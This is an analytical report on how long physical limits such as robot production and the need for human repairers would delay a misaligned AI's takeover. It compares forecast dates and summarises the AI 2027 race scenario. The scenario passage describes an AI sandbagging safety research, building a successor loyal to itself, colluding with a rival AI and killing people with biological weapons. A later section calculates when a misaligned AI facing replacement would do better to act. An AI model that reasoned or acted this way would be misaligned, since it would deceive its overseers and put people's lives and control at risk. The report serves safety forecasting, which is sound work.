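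Binder estimates that this shift would take several years. He tracks it by electricity supply, since everything needs electricity and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Supply would double in about four years and again in another two. Over the same few years, yearly robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. If construction were slower and investment lower, he finds the first doubling could take nearly seven years. Converting existing buildings would hardly help, because most of the surplus is in things like housing, where people still live.

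Binder adds that factories might employ more people during this boom, because goods would sell for high prices while robots were still scarce. If so, workers could still stop production for some years after the technology to replace them existed.

Binder estimates faster growth when he drops the assumption that robots use today's methods. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They can also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which suits an owner with cheap robots. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

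All of these methods exist or once existed, so the faster figure doesn't rely on new inventions. But it combines production data from different decades, and Binder's confidence falls as he includes goods that have changed more since then. The four-to-eight-month range is also a steady rate for an economy that has already reorganized, so it gives little information about the first few years, which matter most for the physical delay.

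### Possible, but how likely?

Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, shared Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". He is right, because an economy that could double every year might not, just as many people save less than they could.

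Binder's argument for likelihood rests on competition. Suppose two countries start level and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years. Few governments would be comfortable in the second country's position. But this argument concerns what states would want once machines could do everything, and it gives no reason to think machines will be able to do so soon.

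The weak links that Jones and Tonetti study are a reason to doubt it. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the last one task in twenty until production had grown twentyfold, which is a little over four doublings. If production doubled every year, engineers would have about four years to automate the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in five, there would be too few of them after a little more than two doublings. The reply also assumes that former office workers can learn the remaining jobs, which is more plausible for carrying parts than for aligning a lithography machine. Advanced chips could become scarce at a similar point, if the doubts about expanding their production are correct.

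Regulation is another possible constraint. Binder expects it to slow deployment but not stop it, because the factories could be built almost anywhere and any state that refused them would lose the wealth to a neighbour. That is plausible for steel and assembly plants but less so for advanced chips, which have few suppliers. The governments that control those suppliers could slow the build-out even in countries that welcomed it, as long as they agreed with one another.

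A reader of Binder's series questioned demand, asking who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for three or four doublings, assuming poor people have the money to buy what they want. Beyond that, growth would need new kinds of goods, or governments that wanted more weapons. Limited demand is therefore a weak reason to expect a long physical delay, because a few doublings could be enough to supply the machines a takeover requires.

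The sceptics' stronger evidence is historical. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy observes that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* similarly argues that it is hard for a leading economy to sustain even 3% annual growth, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years.

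Binder would answer that none of those economies could manufacture workers. Electric motors made each worker more productive, but a country that wanted more workers still had to wait for children to grow up. This is a good answer for the period after full automation, but not for the period before it, when robots still need people to install and repair them. For that earlier period, the most relevant evidence available is the slow spread of Starship's delivery robots and of self-driving cars.

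Binder is less worried about that period because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to that uncertainty. That is reasonable for his question, which is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But those few years could be most of the time a misaligned AI would have to wait for its machines.

### An estimate to repeat at a later date

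We can roughly estimate when robots will be plentiful from three numbers: how many robots companies make now, how many would be enough, and how long production takes to double.

years = doubling time × log₂(target / current production)

Suppose companies make 20,000 humanoid robots a year and the target is 10 million a year. Production would have to grow 500-fold, which is about nine doublings. That would take about nine years if production doubled once a year, or four and a half years if it doubled twice a year.

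The starting figure is already out of date. Counterpoint Research counted 38,000 humanoids in nine months, IT之家 reported, which is a pace of about 51,000 a year. In August, Counterpoint had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. Reaching the same target from 51,000 takes 7.6 doublings. The table starts from this case and changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|
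| 51,000 a year now, doubling every year, target 10 million | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Production now is 20,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Production now is 102,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Only robots for factories and warehouses count, about 8,000 a year | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Target is 50 million a year | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Production doubles every six months | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Production doubles every two years | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The estimate depends most on the doubling time, which is also the hardest of the three numbers to predict. Halving it would save almost four years, while having twice as many robots today would save one, so market researchers' disagreements about how many humanoids exist hardly matter.

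Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, which means shipments doubled about every six months. The third quarter's 16,000 shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, a pace that doubles shipments roughly every eight months. One quarter is thin evidence of a slowdown, but forecasters do expect one. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year to more than 510,000 in 2030, doubling about once a year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a forecast of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, which is a doubling every 16 months.

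If production kept doubling every eight months, it would reach 10 million a year in about five years. IDC's growth rate gives about eight years and the forecast in TechNode gives ten.

Early doublings of robot production are probably easier than later ones. A company that goes from making 5,000 robots a year to 10,000 can rent another building and buy motors from suppliers who already make them for other products. Once an industry makes 5 million a year, doubling production requires building new motor plants and finding enough copper. Industrial robots are an older and larger business, and their number grew by only 9% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years.

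A reader could allow for this by using different doubling times for different periods. Three doublings at eight months each take two years and bring production to about 400,000. If the remaining 4.6 doublings take two years each, as for solar panels and electric cars, the total is about eleven years. If AI-run factories take 14 months per doubling, Binder's figure with delays and higher mining and energy costs, the total is about seven and a half years. Most of the difference depends on whether machines can do the building by then, so this estimate can't replace the missing date of full automation.

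Choosing the target also takes some judgement. If production doubles every year until it reaches 10 million a year, companies will have made a total of about 20 million robots. If these worked around the clock and did the job as well as people, they could replace roughly 84 million workers on 40-hour weeks. That would be plenty to run power stations and chip plants, if the robots could do that work. According to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), Counterpoint expects that over the next five years, service and industrial jobs will overtake entertainment, research and data production as the main source of demand. An AI with 10 million robots that greet visitors would still depend on human repairers about as much as it does now, so anyone repeating the estimate should start with the row for factories and warehouses and check whether those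 robots still need a person nearby.

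## Comparing the physical delay with the date at which misalignment would matter

How long physical limits would delay a misaligned AI depends on when that AI appears as well as when robots become plentiful. If machines could run the whole AI production chain by 2034, an AI able to turn against people in 2030 would have to wait four years, while one that appeared in 2036 wouldn't have to wait at all.

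The comparison needs two dates. The capability date is when a misaligned AI, if there is one, becomes clever enough to use the machinery it needs against people's wishes, assuming it had that machinery. The threshold date is when the economy reaches the physical threshold the reader has chosen. The physical delay is the time from the capability date to the threshold date, or zero if the threshold date comes first.

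### Three possible orders

Kelly's argument has most of its force if AI becomes dangerously capable, say, ten years before the economy can run without human workers. During those years, the AI might be able to deceive its developers and break into computers, but if it wanted to survive, it would have to leave the people who repair the power stations alive and working. People would have ten years to discover its aims, though the delay would protect them more from extinction than from losing control.

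The two dates could also fall close together, because a single advance might determine both. If robots mainly lack intelligence, as Cotra believes, a model good enough to outwit its overseers might also be good enough to make existing robots useful. People would then depend on breakers, trained crews and separate owners without having tested them against an AI that capable.

If automation comes first, AI systems too weak to plot against anyone might run mines and warehouses for ten years before a dangerous one appears. Physical limits would then give no protection unless its plan needed something new. But people would have had ten years to learn, from small failures, where their overrides don't work.

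Automation also brings the capability date forward, because it lowers the intelligence an AI needs to achieve a given effect. To cut off a city's water when the valves are turned by hand, an AI would have to fool dozens of workers who talk to one another. If the valves have motors and a network connection, it would need only one stolen password. So if a forecast that AI will become dangerous in 2040 is right for an economy with hand-turned valves, it might be five years too late for one with motorised valves.

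### How an early AI shortens its own delay

The threshold date also depends on the capability date. Suppose automation would reach the threshold in 2038 with AI no better than today's, but a very capable AI arrives in 2030 and nobody knows it is misaligned. Its owners ask it to design robots and plan factories, which doubles the speed of automation. The remaining eight years of work take four, so the economy reaches the threshold in 2034. The delay is four years, not the eight between 2030 and 2038.

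The table keeps these made-up assumptions and changes only the year in which the AI arrives.

| Capable AI arrives | Years until 2038 | Threshold date with the AI's help | Physical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 2033 | 5 years |
| 2030 | 8 | 2034 | 4 years |
| 2034 | 4 | 2036 | 2 years |
| 2038 | 0 | 2038 | None |

An AI that arrives earlier has to wait longer, but it still gets its machinery sooner.

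Some of the work won't go faster. If two of the eight years were spent curing concrete and testing equipment, the AI would have to do the other six years of work three times as fast to reach the threshold by 2034. However intelligent it was, it couldn't reach the threshold before 2032.

The AI needn't scheme to get this help started. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander argues that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would want to automate the economy quickly whether it was well-meaning or misaligned. A well-meaning one would do so to cure cancer and make everyone rich, and a misaligned one so that it could later kill everyone "without the lights going out". An AI's eagerness to build robots is therefore no evidence either way about its aims.

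Some forecasts already include AI's help. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra said that her ten-year forecast assumes companies will automate physical work and software work in parallel, and that AI will become much more intelligent. Moving her date earlier to allow for smarter AI would therefore count the same help twice.

A delay protects people only if they find the problem and act in time. In the example, they have four years from 2030. If they need three years to discover what the AI wants and eighteen months to agree on a response, they are six months too late. If they discover it after one year, they can refuse the AI's help from 2031. The remaining work would then take six years at the ordinary pace, delaying the threshold date to 2037. They could also stop automating altogether.

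*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect slow responses. AI could speed up technology far more than it speeds up people, meetings and laws. That would be like living through a century of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A four-year delay contains one US presidential election, however much AI changes in that time.

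### The AI that waits in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, April 2025) gives the fullest account of people wasting such a delay. In one of its two endings, called "race", an AI waits while people build what it needs.

A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research. By autumn 2027 it has a model called Agent-4, which secretly works against the company. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

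In the story, Agent-5 is advising senior US officials by December 2027. It could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it doesn't try. This is probably the last month in which people have a chance of keeping control.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and few regulations apply. People who have lost their jobs go there for the high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year, production has reached a million robots a month, and the zones could double in size about once a year without outside trade.

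In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1. People believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the aims of the two AIs. More zones open around the world. People know they would lose a fight with the AIs, but trust grows as the weeks pass without one. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly all people with biological weapons to take the land they still occupy.

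The AI gains control of institutions around the start of 2028 and could probably manage without people sometime in 2029 or 2030. The physical delay keeps people alive for about two years after they lose control. They spend those years building the AI's robots, so the delay doesn't help them regain control.

Robot production in the story looks like it grows too fast. It reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, while humanoid makers were shipping about 51,000 a year in 2026. That increase takes nearly eight doublings, or one about every three months, whereas recent shipments have doubled every six to eight months. The comparison is rough, because the story includes many kinds of robot, and they come largely from converted factories. Alexander's precedent is Willow Run, where Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the US government asked for a factory.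 He is sceptical that a superintelligence could do something similar in one year.

But a slower build-up of robots wouldn't by itself change the outcome. If it took six years, a patient AI with hidden aims could wait until it was done.

The scenario's dates are tentative. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI, and that its median dates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, and that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), MIRI considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario.

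### What has to go right for the AI

Agent-4's aims don't stay completely hidden. It does better on some safety research when OpenBrain's researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Probes of its internals also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. A memo about this reaches the *New York Times*. But the evidence is inconclusive, the Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two of the six had voted the other way, the company would have gone back to a weaker model that people could monitor, as it does in the other ending.

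After that vote the AI has to avoid exposure for more than two years. Suppose there were a 30% chance each year of a discovery that people would act on. The AI would have about a 41% chance of avoiding one for two and a half years and a 12% chance of avoiding one for six, so slower automation would help people. It would help much less if monitoring got worse over time, as it does in the story, where Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it.

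A rival AI could also expose the plan. The Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. The AI Futures Project suggests that two superintelligences could design a successor bound to both their interests, then replace themselves with it step by step while each checked the other. They would need to build an AI with exactly the goals they chose, which nobody can do today. If they couldn't, the weaker AI might get a better offer from people in return for evidence against its rival. If there were ten rivals instead of two, all ten would have to keep the deal secret.

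The AI also needs governments to cooperate. In its short summary, the AI Futures Project writes that the AI easily persuades people to deploy it widely because they already wanted to. This is believable while two countries are racing, but it is less certain that they would keep racing. In the story, China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, and the US president refuses because America is winning. A president more afraid of the technology than of China might have accepted.

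### Why an AI might not wait

Agent-5 can wait because Agent-4 has already dealt with the risk of replacement. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that would produce a successor with different aims, then makes its actual successor loyal to itself. AI companies replace their leading models often, so an AI that couldn't secure a loyal successor might have to act early or lose its chance.

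Suppose a misaligned AI estimates that a takeover would have a 20% chance of success now and a 90% chance in three years. If its developers have a 10% chance of replacing it each year, it has a 73% chance of surviving three years, so waiting gives it a 66% chance of success (0.73 × 0.9). If they have a 50% chance of replacing it each year, waiting gives it an 11% chance, so acting now is better. The two options are equally good when the annual chance of replacement is about 39%. This assumes that the AI cares only about whether it succeeds, and that a failed attempt is no worse for it than being replaced without trying.

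Frequent replacement of AI systems could therefore push a misaligned AI to act while physical limits still hold. Its attempt to take power would be more likely to fail, and failure would alert everyone to the problem. But a failed attempt could still kill a great many people, and a 20% chance of success is far too high to be reassuring.

### Superintelligence from software alone

Alexander describes the more gradual future that sceptics expect, in which a shortage of computing slows AI research while factories and regulations slow automation. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get smarter again. This cycle continues for decades, and the two dates stay fairly close together.

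He and his co-authors expect software to break away from this cycle. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better methods rather than more computing, and researchers could keep improving those methods on the same chips. The main objection is that testing new methods takes computing. Astral Codex Ten answers that many small savings would build on one another, and reports that AI researchers mostly expected to work "somewhat faster" if they had many AI assistants but no extra computing. From this the team forecasts superintelligence in about a year, which is a large conclusion to draw from people's guesses about their own speed.

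If the team is right, superintelligence would arrive in a data centre while the world's factories and power lines were still much as before. This is the situation Kelly described, and the slow experiments he pointed to would still cause a delay. But the delay would begin to shrink at once, because people would put the superintelligence to work on robots.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the year of fastest progress could plausibly take up to five times as long. In five years, companies could install several generations of increasingly capable AI in their factories, so the physical world would have changed by the time superintelligence arrived.

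### Automation helps defenders too

Robots and laboratories can also protect the people an AI might attack. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely change. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors that detect new viruses.

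Buterin guesses that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would bring that below one and the outbreak would die out. The figures are rough, and somebody could design a disease that spreads better than measles.

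He argues that an AI already in a strong position may not attack if the attack would probably fail in part, though he doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. The risk of partial failure should deter an AI with plenty of time and a lot to lose more than one that expects its developers to replace it next month.

Buterin sets three conditions: local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has no rival and has captured governments and the media months before it attacks, so at least two of the conditions have already failed. His argument applies much better to an economy in which many owners use different AIs, and it gives those owners a reason to preserve that diversity.

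Defences also have physical delays. Defenders have to install the lamps in millions of buildings by a date they don't know, while the AI can attack whenever it is ready. Buterin accepts that his argument gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and he would rather it arrived in ten years than in three.

### Slowing AI while robots multiply

In *AI 2040* (2026), AI Futures Project, which also wrote the race ending, proposes a way to gain those years. Under its "Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen says that the development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

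The plan slows gains in AI's intelligence much more than it slows automation. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, explains that AI nearly stops getting smarter around 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Robot production, however, can grow fourfold each year. The cap for the United States in 2032 is 80 million robots. If they worked around the clock as well as people do, they would replace about 336 million workers on 40-hour weeks, close to the whole US population.

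Plan A therefore puts automation first. By 2040 physical limits would give little protection, and people would depend on what they had learned about making AI trustworthy. The plan keeps AI-run industry in monitored zones, makes companies publish their AI research, and lets the United States and China destroy each other's computing if the agreement breaks down. Slow, broad automation would also give many companies and countries experience with AI of similar strength, so no single system would be far ahead of the rest.

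This seems a good exchange if the extra years produce trustworthy AI. If the agreement collapsed halfway, the robots and chips would remain unless those safeguards worked. The review quotes Tom Davidson's worry that the accumulated computing would be "dry tinder" for a faster and more dangerous race. The reviewer replies that the danger depends on how much people know about alignment when the race starts, and they would know more by then. Davidson's worry matters more for the physical delay, because a better understanding of alignment wouldn't slow down a misaligned AI that already had 80 million robots to use.

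The robot cap may also be the hardest part to negotiate. The reviewer points out that a cap based on population would cut China's lead, while the United States would object to one based on how many robots each country already has.

### Current forecasts side by side

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later update shortened the project's forecasts slightly again. An automated coder might be unable to outwit a government, so these dates are better evidence of when AI research might speed up than of the capability date. The year 2030, when superintelligence would have arrived without Plan A, is a closer match for the capability date.

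Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could be dangerous well before it met that standard.

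The table pairs these dates with the physical estimates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist by 2036, and Lee's median estimate of fifty years gives a date of about 2076. If robot production grows at the rates that seemed plausible earlier in this report, it will reach 10 million robots a year between about 2031 and 2037.

| Capability forecast | Physical estimate | Order implied | Weakness of the pair |
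|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superintelligence in 2030 | Cotra: self-sufficient AI by 2036 | Capability first by up to 6 years | Superintelligence might close the gap sooner |
| Cotra: expert-beating AI in the early 2030s | Cotra: self-sufficient AI by 2036 | Capability first by a few years | She thinks such AI could finish the automation in 1–2 years |
| Cotra: expert-beating AI in the early 2030s | Lee: self-sufficient AI in about 2076 | Capability first by about 40 years | The AI would have to be little help with robots for decades |
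| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in 2050 | Lee: self-sufficient AI in about 2076 | Capability first by about 26 years | AI might be dangerous well before 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in 2050 | Cotra: self-sufficient AI by 2036 | Automation first by at least 14 years | Cotra's date assumes much faster progress in AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in 2050 | 10 million robots a year by 2031–2037 | Automation first by 13–19 years | The robots might still need people nearby |

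In every pair but one, AI becomes dangerously capable before it becomes self-sufficient, and the exception combines two incompatible views of AI progress. This order makes sense because machines that could repair anything without human help would need much of the intelligence that makes an AI dangerous. The last pair describes an economy full of robots that still need human help, which is plausible if AI progress is slow.

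Subtracting one median from another ignores the correlation between the dates. Both will probably come early if powerful AI turns out to be easy to build, and late if it is hard. The gap could therefore be much more predictable than either date. Separate forecasts of each date would not show this, so it would be better to ask forecasters directly how many years they expect between the two dates.

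Which comes first depends on the threshold. An AI that controlled institutions while people did the physical work would need little new machinery, since the data centres, power stations and communication networks are already running in 2026. It would still have to stop people from switching it off, and how long that took would depend mostly on how much authority they had already given it.
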